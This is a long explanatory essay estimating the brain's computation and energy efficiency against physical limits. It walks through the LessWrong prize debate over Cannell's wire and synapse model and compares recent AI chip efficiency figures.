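Concentrating on a task raises the brain's glucose consumption by only about 5 percent over rest, according to Jamadar and colleagues. They reviewed studies that tracked radioactive sugar with PET scanners and blood flow with MRI. *The restless brain* put the increase at "often less than 5%" and traced the observation to work by Louis Sokoloff and Seymour Kety more than 50 years earlier.

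Energy use changes more in individual regions than in the brain as a whole. Glucose use in the visual cortex rises by about half when a person goes from darkness to a rich flickering display, while some other regions are less active during a task than at rest. The brain's background activity includes storing memories and regulating the body. Jordan Theriault, a neuroscientist at Northeastern University, suggested to Quanta Magazine that most of this activity goes towards predicting what the body will need next.

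This makes it hard to define how much energy a single thought uses. If a brain uses 20 watts at rest and 21 while concentrating, an hour of work adds only 3,600 joules, but the brain uses about 76,000 joules in total during that hour. The total is the better figure for comparing a person with a machine, because the brain can't do the work without the other 20 watts.

### Four ways to estimate the brain's computation

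Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the funder Open Philanthropy, consulted more than 30 experts for *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). The report estimates how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any task the brain can, given the right software, which may be more than the minimum needed. Carlsmith compares the problem to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows how many bricks are enough to build such a bridge but not the fewest that would work.

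The mechanistic method estimates how much arithmetic it would take to model the brain's signals. Carlsmith assumes 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, each receiving 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, which gives 10^13 to 10^15 synaptic operations per second. The range of spike rates relies on Lennie's energy argument. In the simplest model, each spike adds a fixed amount, the synapse's weight, to the receiving neuron's voltage, which takes one FLOP. Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit precision would be adequate, because most estimates of the information stored in a synapse are a few bits.

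More detailed models need more computation. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar, for example, counts 40 FLOP to model how each spike's effect rises and fades over 20 milliseconds. Allowing up to about 100 FLOP per synaptic operation extends the range to 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith finds 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s plausible for signalling and learning together, and thinks the arguments for lower numbers are stronger than those for higher ones. A simulation that updated every synapse each millisecond, whether or not a spike arrived, would need 10^17 to 10^18 updates a second, which must then be multiplied by the FLOP per update.

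The weakness of this method is that nobody knows how much biological detail a model can leave out. When Carlsmith wrote, researchers had had a wiring map of the worm *C. elegans* for over 30 years, but they still had no simulation of its 302 neurons that behaved like the worm in a wide range of situations. Sandberg and Nick Bostrom had earlier calculated that a brain model would need anywhere from 10^15 FLOP/s, if it represented groups of neurons, to 10^43 FLOP/s, if it followed single molecules.

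The functional method avoids that problem by starting with what a part of the brain does. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a computer could do the retina's work with 10^9 calculations a second, then scaled this up by the size of the brain to get 10^14 for the whole brain. Carlsmith gives such estimates less weight because the retina may not be typical of the brain and nobody is sure how much arithmetic a full replacement would need. Some later neural-network models of retinal cells suggest higher numbers. Scientists also do not fully know what function an artificial system would have to reproduce to replace the visual cortex.

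Physics supplies the limit method. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, the Landauer limit is 2.97 × 10^-21 joules per bit. If the brain spent all of its 20 watts on erasures at that minimum cost, it could perform

$$\frac{20 \text{ J/s}}{2.97 \times 10^{-21} \text{ J}} \approx 7 \times 10^{21} \text{ erasures per second}$$

Sandberg's earlier calculation gave about 1.6 × 10^22 erasures per second, because it used 1.3 × 10^-21 joules for the limit, less than half the correct value. Both figures are only upper bounds on how many erasures the brain performs. Converting them into FLOP/s requires assuming how many bits each operation erases. At eight bits per operation, the corrected ceiling falls to about 8 × 10^20 operations per second. Carlsmith thinks it unlikely that the brain's tasks require more computation than this method allows, but does not consider the method conclusive. The calculation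 doesn't apply to any computation the brain might do without erasing information.

The communication method estimates the brain's computation from the traffic between neurons. AI Impacts, a forecasting research group, estimated that signals in the brain cross between 1.8 × 10^13 and 6.4 × 10^14 connections a second. Computers in a small sample performed about 600 FLOP for each connection crossed in a standard test of communication. A brain with the same ratio would perform roughly 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. But if the brain spends most of its signalling energy on communication, as Levy and Calvert found, there is little reason to expect the same ratio. Carlsmith discusses this method briefly and did not vet the estimates.

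Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to perform the brain's tasks, and less than 10 percent likely that they require more than 10^21. He calls the numbers back-of-the-envelope calculations and warns that the experts who agreed to talk may have favoured lower estimates. Most older estimates came from multiplying the number of synapses by firing rates, so their agreement adds little confidence. A computer would also need enough memory, and enough bandwidth to move data in and out of it, and a FLOP/s figure doesn't measure either.

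### Operations per joule

The table divides two common estimates of the brain's operations per second by the two common figures for its power. The last column compares the energy per operation with the Landauer limit for a single bit at body temperature.

| Operations per second | Power | Operations per joule | Joules per operation | Multiple of the one-bit limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 20 W | 5 × 10^12 | 2 × 10^-13 | 67 million |
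| 10^14 | 10 W | 10^13 | 10^-13 | 34 million |
| 10^15 | 20 W | 5 × 10^13 | 2 × 10^-14 | 6.7 million |
| 10^15 | 10 W | 10^14 | 10^-14 | 3.4 million |

The efficiency estimates vary by a factor of 20, enough to change whether a chip is more or less efficient than the brain. A chip that performed 10^13 operations per joule would be twice as efficient as the brain in the first row but a tenth as efficient as the brain in the last. Carlsmith's full range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s gives efficiencies from 5 × 10^11 to 10^16 per joule, a factor of 20,000. Some published figures lie near the top of that range. *Physical principles for scalable neural recording* cites an estimate by Sarpeshkar of at least 10^17 operations per second on about 15 watts, or nearly 7 × 10^15 per joule, and cautions against taking the analogy with digital computers literally.

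Lennie's figures provide a check on the energy per operation. A spike uses 2.4 × 10^9 ATP molecules in total, or about 2 × 10^-10 joules, and reaches about 17,500 synapses, so each synaptic operation adds about 10^-14 joules. But the cortex also uses energy to maintain its resting voltages and repair its cells. Dividing all of its ATP use by about 5 × 10^13 synaptic operations a second gives nearly 10^-13 joules per operation. Much of the spread in the table could therefore arise without disagreement about biology, because some estimates include this fixed energy use and others leave it out.

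### Synaptic operations are not FLOP

All of these figures treat a synaptic operation as roughly one or a few FLOPs. A commenter on *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, a LessWrong post announcing the winners of a contest for criticism of Cannell's estimates, objected that the two are different kinds of quantity. FLOP/s measures performance that an outsider can test. A machine rated at a million FLOP/s can take a million pairs of numbers each second and return their sums or products. A synaptic operation is an event inside a mechanism, and no externally measurable output corresponds to a given number of them.

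A person may need minutes to multiply two long decimals, a rate the comment puts at less than 0.008 FLOP/s. At 20 watts, that is at most 0.0004 FLOP per joule. The Titan X graphics processor achieves 25 billion FLOP per joule, so by this measure it is at least 60 trillion times as efficient as a brain. The comparison is valid but useless for forecasting, because mental arithmetic is not the work people want AI to take over. *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* also warns that assigning a FLOP/s figure to a nervous system is "at least not trivial" and may be a mismeasurement.

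Part of Cannell's argument holds despite the objection. *Brain Efficiency* treats a synapse as performing something like a low-precision analogue multiplication, and compares its energy use with the minimum another device would need for the same operation. This comparison doesn't require a claim about how many FLOP/s the brain performs, but it must match the precision and count the energy used by memory and wiring in both. It shows how efficiently the brain performs its own operations, not whether an intelligent machine needs them.

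If Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, a computer that delivers 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule could run the necessary software on 20 watts, assuming it had adequate memory and bandwidth. Better software might need far fewer operations, so a less efficient chip could still match the brain on the same power. The computer scientist Paul Christiano told Carlsmith that he expected little room for savings on at least some tasks, because he thought the brain's methods for them were close to maximally efficient and used most of its resources. If that is right, the brain's operation count is a better guide to the minimum any machine would need.

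One can compare the energy efficiency of a person and a machine without converting synaptic operations into FLOP by measuring the energy each uses to complete the same task to the same standard. The result will vary by task, and the comparison is possible only for tasks that both can do. The comment on Cannell's contest gave new olympiad-level mathematics problems as an example of work that machines could not yet do. AI systems now solve such problems, so the energy comparison has become possible for them.

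## Is the brain close to the physical limit?

Yudkowsky thinks the brain uses half a million times as much energy as thermodynamics requires. Cannell thinks it is within about a factor of ten of the limit for a machine of its size. They disagree so widely mainly because they have different machines in mind. But Cannell also derived part of his limit from a theory of wires, and physicists who examined that theory rejected it.

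### Half a million times

In a passage that *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* quotes at length, Yudkowsky allows that ATP synthase, the enzyme that makes ATP, may be close to 100 percent efficient. But evolution has had more than 1.5 billion years to refine that enzyme, and brains are much newer. He says the brain is inefficient because a neuron, before it can fire again, has to pump thousands of ions in and out of each stretch of its axon and of its dendrites, the fibres that bring signals in.

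The passage contains no calculation, but common estimates of the brain's activity can reproduce the figure. Suppose the brain performs 10^15 synaptic operations per second on 20 watts, and each multiplies two 8-bit numbers and then discards them. Each operation uses 2 × 10^-14 joules. Erasing 16 bits at body temperature requires at least 4.8 × 10^-20 joules, so the brain uses about 420,000 times the minimum. If it performs 10^14 operations per second instead, it uses about 4.2 million times the minimum. Yudkowsky may have reached the figure another way.

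Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel (2023), in *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency*, offered money for careful reviews of Cannell's physics, and most of the argument took place in the comments. One participant redid the calculation and found a millionfold gap plausible for some estimates of the brain's computation but not for others.

Cannell takes Yudkowsky's passage to mean that biology is wasteful even among machines that discard their signal energy, and he thinks this is false. He rejects the reading that Yudkowsky was comparing the brain with a reversible computer, because Yudkowsky never mentions reversible computing and ion pumping would be irrelevant to that comparison.

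### Cannell's estimate

*Brain Efficiency* estimates the minimum energy a conventional machine would need to do the brain's work. It starts from the energy of a single bit, which is about 1 eV if the bit must be reliable, or 0.1 eV if the machine can tolerate or correct frequent errors.

Cannell then treats a wire as a chain of tiny computers, or tiles, each of which copies a bit from its neighbour on one side to its neighbour on the other. He takes the size of a tile from the electron's quantum wavelength, which is about 1 nanometre at 1 eV. If every tile uses 1 eV to pass on a bit, the energy per unit of length is

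$$\frac{1\ \text{eV}}{1\ \text{nm}} = 1.6 \times 10^{-19}\ \text{J/nm} = 160\ \text{fJ/mm}$$

where a femtojoule (fJ) is 10^-15 joules. Cannell rounds this to 100 fJ per bit per millimetre, and gives 10 fJ for 0.1 eV signals with elaborate error correction. Published figures for the wires on real chips fall in the same range, and he says that his model often predicted such values before he looked them up. For the brain, he assumes that each fibre carries about 10 bits a second. A million kilometres of fibre, or 10^18 nanometres, then needs about 1 watt for reliable signals and 0.1 watts for less reliable ones.

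The last part of the estimate concerns synapses. Cannell compares a synaptic operation to an analogue multiplication, in which the size of a signal depends on how many charge carriers cross a barrier. Individual carriers cross at random, so the count fluctuates. With *N* carriers at the brain's low voltages, this noise uses up about half of the information that the count could otherwise hold:

$$\text{bits of precision} \approx \log_2 N - \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 N = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 N$$

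Eight bits of precision therefore require 2^16 carriers, or 65,536, which Cannell rounds to 100,000. He notes that about as many ions cross the receiving membrane when a real synapse transmits a signal. At 0.1 eV per carrier, each operation needs about 6,600 eV, or 10^-15 joules, so 10^14 to 10^15 operations per second need 0.1 to 1 watt.

Wires and synapses together account for between 0.2 and 2 watts. Cannell estimates that the brain uses 10 watts, which is 5 to 50 times as much, so he concludes that it is "within an OOM or so" (order of magnitude) of the physical limit.

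The same figures show why Cannell rejects Yudkowsky's claim. At 10^14 operations per second, a millionfold improvement on the brain's 10 watts would leave 0.6 eV per operation, which is less than Cannell allows for one reliable bit, let alone a multiplication. In the replies to *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, he used 10^15 operations per second, which leaves only 0.06 eV. He added that better wires could not provide the millionfold improvement either, because wires use about 90 percent of the energy, not 99.999 percent.

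### Must a bit lose its energy?

When DaemonicSigil objected that a machine need not lose all the energy it uses to represent a bit, Cannell also answered that the Landauer limit applies only to erasures that take infinitely long or fail half the time. He was right that reaching the limit takes infinitely long, but it doesn't require failures, since the minimum for a perfectly reliable erasure is still only *kT* ln 2.

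In the prize thread, DaemonicSigil reported from a longer calculation that energy on the order of *kT* is enough to erase a bit with high reliability, so the figure of roughly 50 *kT* is not universal. The experimenters in Lyon, for instance, lowered the barrier before they pushed the glass bead across, so the erasure could release far less heat than the barrier's original height would suggest.

However, the bead is a poor model for a chip. The laser that raised and lowered its barrier used far more energy than the erasure released, and an ordinary logic gate has no way to lower a barrier gently and recover the energy. Cannell's 1 eV is a reasonable estimate for circuits that discard the energy in their signals.

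### Ten thousand molecules for one signal

Yudkowsky wrote in the prize thread that sending a spike across a synapse takes about 10,000 neurotransmitter molecules, and that thousands of ions then flow through the next cell's membrane. The cells must pump all these molecules and ions back, he argued, and every step is irreversible. He could not see how such a system could be within even three orders of magnitude of the physical limit.

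Cannell replied that a synapse does much more than switch a bit. It stores a connection strength (a weight), multiplies the incoming signal by it, passes on the result and adjusts the weight as the brain learns. By his reading of the research, a circuit that did all this would need 10,000 to 100,000 transistors or more, each using 1 eV per operation plus about 10 eV more for wiring. Yudkowsky answered that none of this explained why the job required a 10,000-fold redundancy of molecules.

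Cannell's formula offers a partial explanation. Ten thousand carriers give about 6.6 bits of precision, because averaging over many random events reduces the noise. But this is an inefficient way to represent a number, because each extra bit of precision requires four times as many carriers, whereas a digital memory needs only one more cell.

DaemonicSigil made a similar point about multiplication. Physics doesn't require a machine to multiply in analogue form, and a digital multiplication that erases two 8-bit inputs must use at least 2 × 8 × 0.02 = 0.32 eV. Cannell's analogue figure is about 20,000 times higher. Cannell called the comparison nonsense because it ignores how multipliers work. A standard 8-bit multiplier forms 64 one-bit products and then adds them in stages, and a conventional circuit discards the energy of each intermediate signal. To get near 0.32 eV, a machine would have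 to clear those intermediate results without erasing them, which again requires reversible computing. Cannell estimates that in conventional circuits, digital multiplication overtakes analogue at roughly 8 bits, so an analogue synapse is not an obviously wasteful design.

Cannell's choice of 8 bits is more open to question. At 5 bits, the number of carriers falls from 65,536 to 1,024, and the minimum power for all the brain's synapses falls from 0.1–1 watt to 2–16 milliwatts. *Brain Efficiency* itself cites measurements of about 5 bits for synapses in the hippocampus, a region important for memory. Cannell assumes more because energy rises so steeply with precision that the most precise synapses dominate the average, and because learning requires finer weights than using what the brain has already learned. Artificial networks do need finer weights for learning, but they are indirect evidence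 about synapses.

Another participant doubted that efficient parts imply an efficient whole. A logic gate from the 1980s may have needed all the energy it used, given its design, but a gate with much smaller transistors could do the same job with far less. The brain may also contain many neurons that contribute little to its results. Cannell replied that the same is true of a student's first neural network on a GPU, yet engineers still count the GPU's operations in the usual way. He regards wasted operations as a software fault, and his estimate covers only the hardware.

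### Do wires have a minimum energy per nanometre?

Thermodynamics sets no minimum on the energy needed to move information. DaemonicSigil gives the example of a hard drive drifting through space, which carries its data any distance without using energy. Cannell accepts that light and superconducting wires can carry signals with very little loss. But he argues that optical parts are far too large to replace the short wires on a chip, since the wavelength of light is about 1,000 times that of an electron, and that superconductors are even less practical. The remaining dispute was therefore about ordinary metal wires.

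Cannell asked his critics to imagine cutting a wire in half. The first half must transmit the bit to the second, so each half must use energy for a transmission. Cutting the halves again doubles the number of transmissions, and the process stops only at the smallest possible piece of wire. Each piece could avoid erasing its previous bit, but then thermal noise would accumulate along the chain until it destroyed the signal.

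Steven Byrnes, who has a doctorate in physics, answered with textbook electronics in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (2023). He explains that a transistor sends a bit by connecting a wire to one of two fixed voltages, and the whole wire then settles at that voltage. If the voltage on a 100-micrometre wire rises over a tenth of a nanosecond, a signal at half the speed of light would travel 15 millimetres in that time, 150 times the wire's length, so the voltage rises along the whole wire together.

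The Landauer limit applies when a machine merges distinct states. Copying a bit from one tile to the next would have to release heat if the two tiles could start as 00, 01, 10 or 11 but could only end as 00 or 11. But neighbouring stretches of this wire never hold different values, so copying merges no states.

Chip wires lose energy for another reason: the circuit has to charge or discharge their capacitance whenever the bit changes, and this *CV*² loss grows with the square of the voltage. An ordinary transistor needs about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, 20 times the voltage associated with thermal energy. A wire on its own would need only 0.7 millivolts, which is 20 times its thermal noise. Chips use the higher voltage for both, so their wires lose (500/0.7)², or about 500,000, times as much energy as the signal requires. Byrnes rounds this to 6 orders of magnitude, and its resemblance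 to Yudkowsky's figure for the brain is a coincidence.

To exploit that gap, engineers would need a new kind of switch or billions of microscopic voltage converters. Byrnes credits the idea to Eli Yablonovitch, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, whose research centre received 50 million dollars over ten years from the US National Science Foundation. Candidates include transistors that rely on quantum tunnelling, mechanical switches that open and close a contact, and pairs of piezoelectric blocks that convert a small voltage into a larger one. An IBM group worked on the blocks but seems to have given up. Byrnes thinks several of these approaches are physically sound but does not expect them in commercial chips soon.

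### Why the tile model fits real chips

If the tile model is wrong, its agreement with real chips needs another explanation. Ege Erdil, another participant, thought the agreement was too close to be chance, but suspected that some other length of about a nanometre explained it.

A comment under Byrnes's post cites a measured capacitance of 0.15 femtofarads per micrometre for wires in one of Intel's manufacturing processes. At 1 volt, such a wire holds about 940 extra electrons per micrometre, or roughly one per nanometre, and charging it takes about 75 fJ per millimetre. Cannell's model also has one electron per nanometre, each with an energy of 1 eV, so it gives nearly the same result.

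The two explanations predict different energies at lower voltages. At a tenth of a volt, the charging energy falls a hundredfold to 0.75 fJ per millimetre, while Cannell's estimate falls only tenfold, to 10 fJ. Today's chips cannot take advantage of that difference because their transistors need the higher voltage.

Cannell took the tiles from work by Ralph Cavin and Victor Zhirnov on the limits of chip technology. A commenter who checked their papers found that the model describes a processor whose switches and wires have shrunk as far as possible. Each switch must pass its output to about four others, and the wire must hold enough electrons for all four to detect the signal. A fixed energy per tile is a convenient approximation for those short wires. For longer wires, Cavin and Zhirnov use the ordinary capacitance formula, as Byrnes does.

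Cannell replied that he regretted calling his wire energy "fundamental". He had meant a trade-off between size and energy in nanoscale devices that dissipate their signals. He still saw evidence for that trade-off in biology, since by his figures the thinnest axons use about 1 eV per bit per nanometre, and axons with an insulating sheath use about a thirtieth of that, close to the figures for copper wires on chips. But an axon, unlike a copper wire, regenerates its spike along the way, and its pumps must then use energy to restore the ions along each stretch. The tile picture therefore describes axons better than metal wires, and the similarity in energy does not show that metal wires must work the same way.

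### A coaxial cable as a test

Cannell said he would change his mind at once if someone could point to a conventional wire at room temperature that used clearly less than 2 × 10^-21 joules per bit per nanometre, or 2 fJ per bit per millimetre. Erdil complained that critics kept calling the model unphysical without giving an example that broke it. A commenter called spxtr, a physicist who works in nanoelectronics, then worked through the case of a rigid coaxial cable 100 metres long:

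1. At 5 gigahertz, the cable loses 10.9 decibels over its length. If 1 watt goes in, about 80 milliwatts come out and 920 milliwatts heat the cable.
2. Thermal noise power is *kT* times the bandwidth. At 370 kelvin, the top of the cable's temperature range, and 5 gigahertz, it is 2.6 × 10^-11 watts.
3. The Shannon–Hartley theorem gives the highest rate at which a noisy channel can carry data without error. For bandwidth *B*, signal power *S* and noise power *N*,

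$$C = B \log_2\left(1 + \frac{S}{N}\right) \approx 5 \times 10^9 \times 31.5 \approx 1.6 \times 10^{11}\ \text{bits per second}$$

4. Dividing the heat by the data rate and by the length of 10^5 millimetres gives

$$\frac{0.92\ \text{W}}{1.6 \times 10^{11}\ \text{bits/s} \times 10^5\ \text{mm}} \approx 0.06\ \text{fJ per bit per millimetre}$$

The original comment, with slightly different rounding, gives 0.05. Either figure is around 200 times below the bottom of Cannell's range.

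The conclusion does not depend on this data rate, which would require a receiver to distinguish more signal levels than any real one could. If the cable instead carries a two-level signal at 5 billion bits a second on 1 milliwatt, the received signal is still 3 million times stronger than the thermal noise, and the cable loses about 0.002 fJ per bit per millimetre. Weaker signals use even less energy per bit. Erdil calculated that as the power approaches zero, the loss predicted by spxtr's formula falls to 3.3 × 10^-25 joules per bit per millimetre, although the data rate also falls to zero.

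Ordinary circuit boards give a similar result. Signal Integrity Journal's *How Interconnects Work* calculates that a 1-volt signal delivers 10 milliwatts to a standard 100-ohm line. At its example link's rate of 112 billion bits a second, that is 89 fJ per bit for the entire line. Even if the line absorbed all of that energy, the loss would be less than 2 fJ per bit per millimetre for any line longer than 45 millimetres.

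Cannell responded with manufacturers' figures for network cables, which he put at 1 to 5 fJ per bit per millimetre. One copper cable, rated at half a watt for 40 billion bits a second over 15 metres, works out at 0.8 fJ, somewhat below his threshold. spxtr pointed out that these ratings include the powered electronics at each end, and that some give only a maximum, so they are weak evidence of the loss in the wire. Cannell also argued that steady losses don't include the energy needed to set electrons moving for each new bit. Another participant replied that measured cable losses already include any such effect.

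His better reply is that a coaxial cable is many thousands of times thicker than a wire on a chip and, like an optical link, needs bulky devices to send and receive its signals. The cable also carries pulses that are short compared with its length, so the whole cable never has to charge at once. A chip wire is so short that the circuit must charge all of it each time the bit changes. DaemonicSigil agreed that the cable calculation does not apply to such wires.

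The cable is a counterexample to the claim that every nanometre of metal must use a fixed amount of energy to pass on a bit, but it does not show that anyone can build chip wires with such low losses. Byrnes's argument about voltage applies directly to chip wires, but the possible savings depend on switches that nobody has yet made practical.

### Size and cooling

Cannell's claim that the brain is "within an OOM or so" of the physical limit applies to a machine the size of the brain. A smaller machine would use less energy to send signals because its wires would be shorter. He estimates that the brain's radius is probably about ten times larger than it needs to be, and at most a hundred times. Shrinking the radius tenfold would reduce the minimum power for reliable wiring from 1 watt to 0.1 watts.

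He argued that heat prevents this. The brain gives off 10 watts through a surface of about 0.01 square metres. If it could lose heat only by radiation, it would settle at about 90 degrees Celsius, and a brain with a tenth of the radius would reach nearly 1,200 kelvin.

John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, objected that brains and chips are cooled mainly by direct contact with blood or coolant, not by radiation. The brain is at most about 2.5 degrees warmer than its blood, so liquid nitrogen could provide a temperature difference about 100 times larger. Wentworth also suggested, less confidently, that a shrunken brain might not run any hotter, because its wires would produce less heat and the heat would travel a shorter distance.

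Cannell said he had used the radiation formula only to show how hot an uncooled device would become. He disputed Wentworth's scaling, arguing that shorter wires don't reduce the energy used by synapses, while the surface available for cooling shrinks with the square of the radius. Even if he is right, the temperatures he calculated are for a brain in a vacuum. They help explain why an animal has a large, cool brain, but they don't limit a machine with pumps and refrigeration. Near the Landauer limit, though, refrigeration would allow a smaller machine without reducing its total energy use.

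### The outcome of the prize contest

Gietelink Oldenziel had promised to reward contributions that moved the debate forward, without ruling on who was right. In July 2023, after more than 100 technical comments, *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* named Erdil, DaemonicSigil and Byrnes as winners of $150 each. Cannell himself contributed to the prize money, along with Gietelink Oldenziel and Eli Tyre. The post reproduces spxtr's cable calculation in full.

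Gietelink Oldenziel, the organiser, had at first strongly sympathised with Cannell's views and had even given a talk on them. By the end he was much more sceptical and thought the tile model was probably invalid, though he still found many of Cannell's points about the design of brains and computers sensible. He describes himself as a layman, so his change of mind is weaker evidence than the calculations that prompted it. Cannell did not concede that the model was wrong.

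### What fails as physics and what survives as engineering

The table shows how much each assumption matters by comparing a brain with machines that do the same operations under different limits. The comparison assumes that the brain performs 10^14 synaptic operations per second on 10 watts, or about 620,000 eV per operation.

| Wires | Synapses | Minimum energy per operation | Headroom above the brain |
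|---|---|---|---|
| 1 eV per nanometre | 8-bit analogue | 69,000 eV | 9 times |
| 0.1 eV per nanometre | 8-bit analogue | 13,000 eV | 50 times |
| No loss | 8-bit analogue | 6,600 eV | 95 times |
| 0.1 eV per nanometre | 5-bit analogue | 6,300 eV | 100 times |
| No loss | 5-bit analogue | 100 eV | 6,000 times |
| No loss | 16 bits erased at the Landauer limit | 0.3 eV | 2 million times |

If the brain performs 10^15 operations per second, it uses less energy on each operation, and the headroom shrinks to a factor of about 5 in the first row and 200,000 in the last.

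Cannell's claim is false as a statement about thermodynamics. No law of physics requires a wire to lose a fixed amount of energy per nanometre, a reliable erasure to release 1 eV, or a multiplier to use 65,000 charge carriers. Yudkowsky's factor of half a million falls between the two estimates in the last row, so it is a reasonable figure for the brain's distance from the Landauer limit. But a machine could approach that limit only with nearly lossless wires and reversible logic inside its multipliers. If Yudkowsky meant that conventional hardware could improve on the brain by that factor, he was wrong.

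Cannell's narrower claim is much better supported. A machine that discards its signal energy and drives its wires at ordinary transistor voltages could do the brain's operations with perhaps a tenth to a hundredth of the brain's energy, and nothing in the debate shows how it could use only a millionth. Low-voltage switches would allow a larger improvement over the brain, possibly a factor of thousands if 5-bit synapses are precise enough. All the figures for analogue machines are estimates for known kinds of device.

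## How efficient chips are and how far they can improve

The best AI chips of 2026 perform 10 to 20 trillion 4-bit operations per joule. The most detailed public estimate puts the limit of present chip technology a few hundred times higher. That factor depends heavily on numerical precision, and the estimate omits much of the energy that real chips use to move data.

### The trend since 1946

Modern microprocessors perform about a quadrillion times as many computations per joule as ENIAC, the 1946 American computer. Engineers call this trend Koomey's law, after the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) reports that FLOP per joule doubled every 1.5 years until 2000 and every 2.7 years afterwards. The first rate gives a hundredfold gain in a decade, and the second a thirteenfold gain. At the later rate, the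 40 doublings that Krauss wanted would take 108 years, compared with the 63 that Sandberg calculated from the older trend.

The slowdown happened mainly because engineers could no longer keep lowering the voltage. For decades they had saved energy by lowering it each time they shrank the transistors, but transistors leak too much current when the voltage is very low. Horowitz (2014) concluded that, because voltage scaling had ended, power had replaced the number of transistors as the main limit on computing performance.

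The measured rate at which AI chips become more energy-efficient depends on the sample and the number format. A 2023 study by the research group Epoch AI found that efficiency at 32-bit precision doubled every 3.0 years in chips used for machine learning and every 2.7 years in GPUs generally. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) found that the efficiency of leading chips doubled faster, every two years. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) gives two different rates. One is growth of 40 percent a year, which doubles efficiency in 2.1 years, and the other is a doubling every 2.7 years, which is growth of 29 percent a year. In its example, Nvidia's B200 of 2024 does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 of 2020, which is growth of about 32 percent a year.

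### Better hardware or shorter numbers?

The table divides each chip's peak speed by its power, and gives the result in trillions of operations per joule.

| Chip | Power | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 (2022) | 700 W | 1.4 | 2.8 | not supported |
| Nvidia B200 (2024) | about 1,000 W | 2.2 | 4.5 | 9 |
| Microsoft Maia 200 (2026) | 750 W | – | 6.7 | 13 |
| Nvidia Rubin (2026) | 1,800–2,300 W | 1.7–2.2 | 7.6–9.7 | 15–19 |

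The B200's speeds come from Epoch AI's hardware data at 16 bits, The Next Web's *Google splits its next TPU in two* at 8 bits and SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* at 4 bits. Microsoft's *Maia 200* gives that chip's speeds as minimums. For Rubin, the table uses 35 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second. Nvidia advertises 50 quadrillion, but the chip can reach that speed only by skipping some multiplications by zero. The range for Rubin's power comes from AgentWiki's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin*, a less authoritative source, so the last row is approximate.

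Efficiency rose 11- to 14-fold in about four years, from the H100's best 16-bit figure to Rubin's best 4-bit figure. Most of that gain came from using numbers with fewer bits. At 16 bits, Rubin is only 1.2 to 1.6 times as efficient as the H100, because it is four times as fast but draws about three times the power. At 8 bits, the gain is 2.7- to 3.4-fold, or 28 to 36 percent a year, which is close to the long-run trend. Comparing 16-bit with 4-bit figures overstates hardware progress, but because Nvidia has devoted more of each new chip to low-precision arithmetic, the 16-bit comparison understates it.

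Numbers with fewer bits need smaller multipliers and less data movement. As a rule of thumb, halving the bits doubles a chip's speed. Common formats for AI have already shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, and Epoch AI sees little or no room to shrink them further. If so, future gains will have to come from the hardware alone, and comparisons between chips using different formats are a poor guide to those gains.

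Google's chips show the same difficulty. The Next Web puts Ironwood, Google's 2025 chip, at about 2.8 times the H100's performance per watt. If that comparison is at 8 bits, Ironwood performs roughly 8 trillion operations per joule. ServeTheHome's *Google’s TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that the next training chip, the TPU 8t, roughly doubles Ironwood's performance per watt. The TPU 8t supports 4-bit arithmetic and Ironwood does not, so some of that doubling may also come from lower precision. Specialisation also contributes, because Google now makes separate chips for training and running models, and each can omit circuits that only the other needs.

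All of these figures are for chips at peak speed. Training typically reaches 20 to 70 percent of that peak, and a data centre also has to power its memory, processors, network and cooling. Nvidia's specification for a 100-megawatt site lists 40,000 Rubin GPUs, or one for every 2.5 kilowatts, and 14 trillion 4-bit operations per joule for the whole site. That looks optimistic, because Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the GPUs' share of power in AI data centres at about 40 percent. At that share, each Rubin GPU would get only 1 kilowatt, about half its rated power. If the GPUs ran at full power and used 40 percent of the total, the site would perform only 6 to 8 trillion operations per joule.

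### Why moving data costs more than arithmetic

Ho and colleagues collected typical figures for how much energy modern chips use, mostly per bit. The table converts them to the energy needed to handle one 16-bit number, in picojoules (pJ, or 10^-12 joules).

| Event | Energy | Multiple of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| One 16-bit operation | 0.15 pJ | 1 |
| Moving a 16-bit number across the chip | 9.6 pJ | 64 |
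| Reading a 16-bit number from main memory | 80 pJ | 530 |
| Sending a 16-bit number to another chip | 16–160 pJ | 110–1,100 |

Arithmetic takes little energy because its circuits are tiny and close together, whereas a long wire has far more capacitance to charge than a transistor. Shrinking a transistor reduces its energy use roughly with the square of its dimensions, but shrinking a wire does not help in the same way because its capacitance stays at about 2 picofarads per centimetre. The total length of wire on a chip has also grown to several kilometres. Wires used about half the switching energy in a processor studied in 2004, and Ho and colleagues think the share used by wires has probably grown since.

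AI chips save energy on memory traffic by using each number many times after reading it. Multiplying two matrices of 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns takes a billion multiplications and about as many additions, which use 0.3 millijoules at the table's rate. If the chip reads both matrices once and writes the answer once, it moves 3 million numbers to or from memory, which uses another 0.24 millijoules. If it read two numbers from memory for every multiplication, the reads would use 160 millijoules, more than 500 times the energy of the arithmetic.

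Even when data is reused well, it still has to move within the chip. An H100 at peak speed uses about 0.7 pJ for each 16-bit operation, nearly five times the table's figure for the arithmetic alone. The rest of the energy goes to moving data, controlling the circuits and other overhead.

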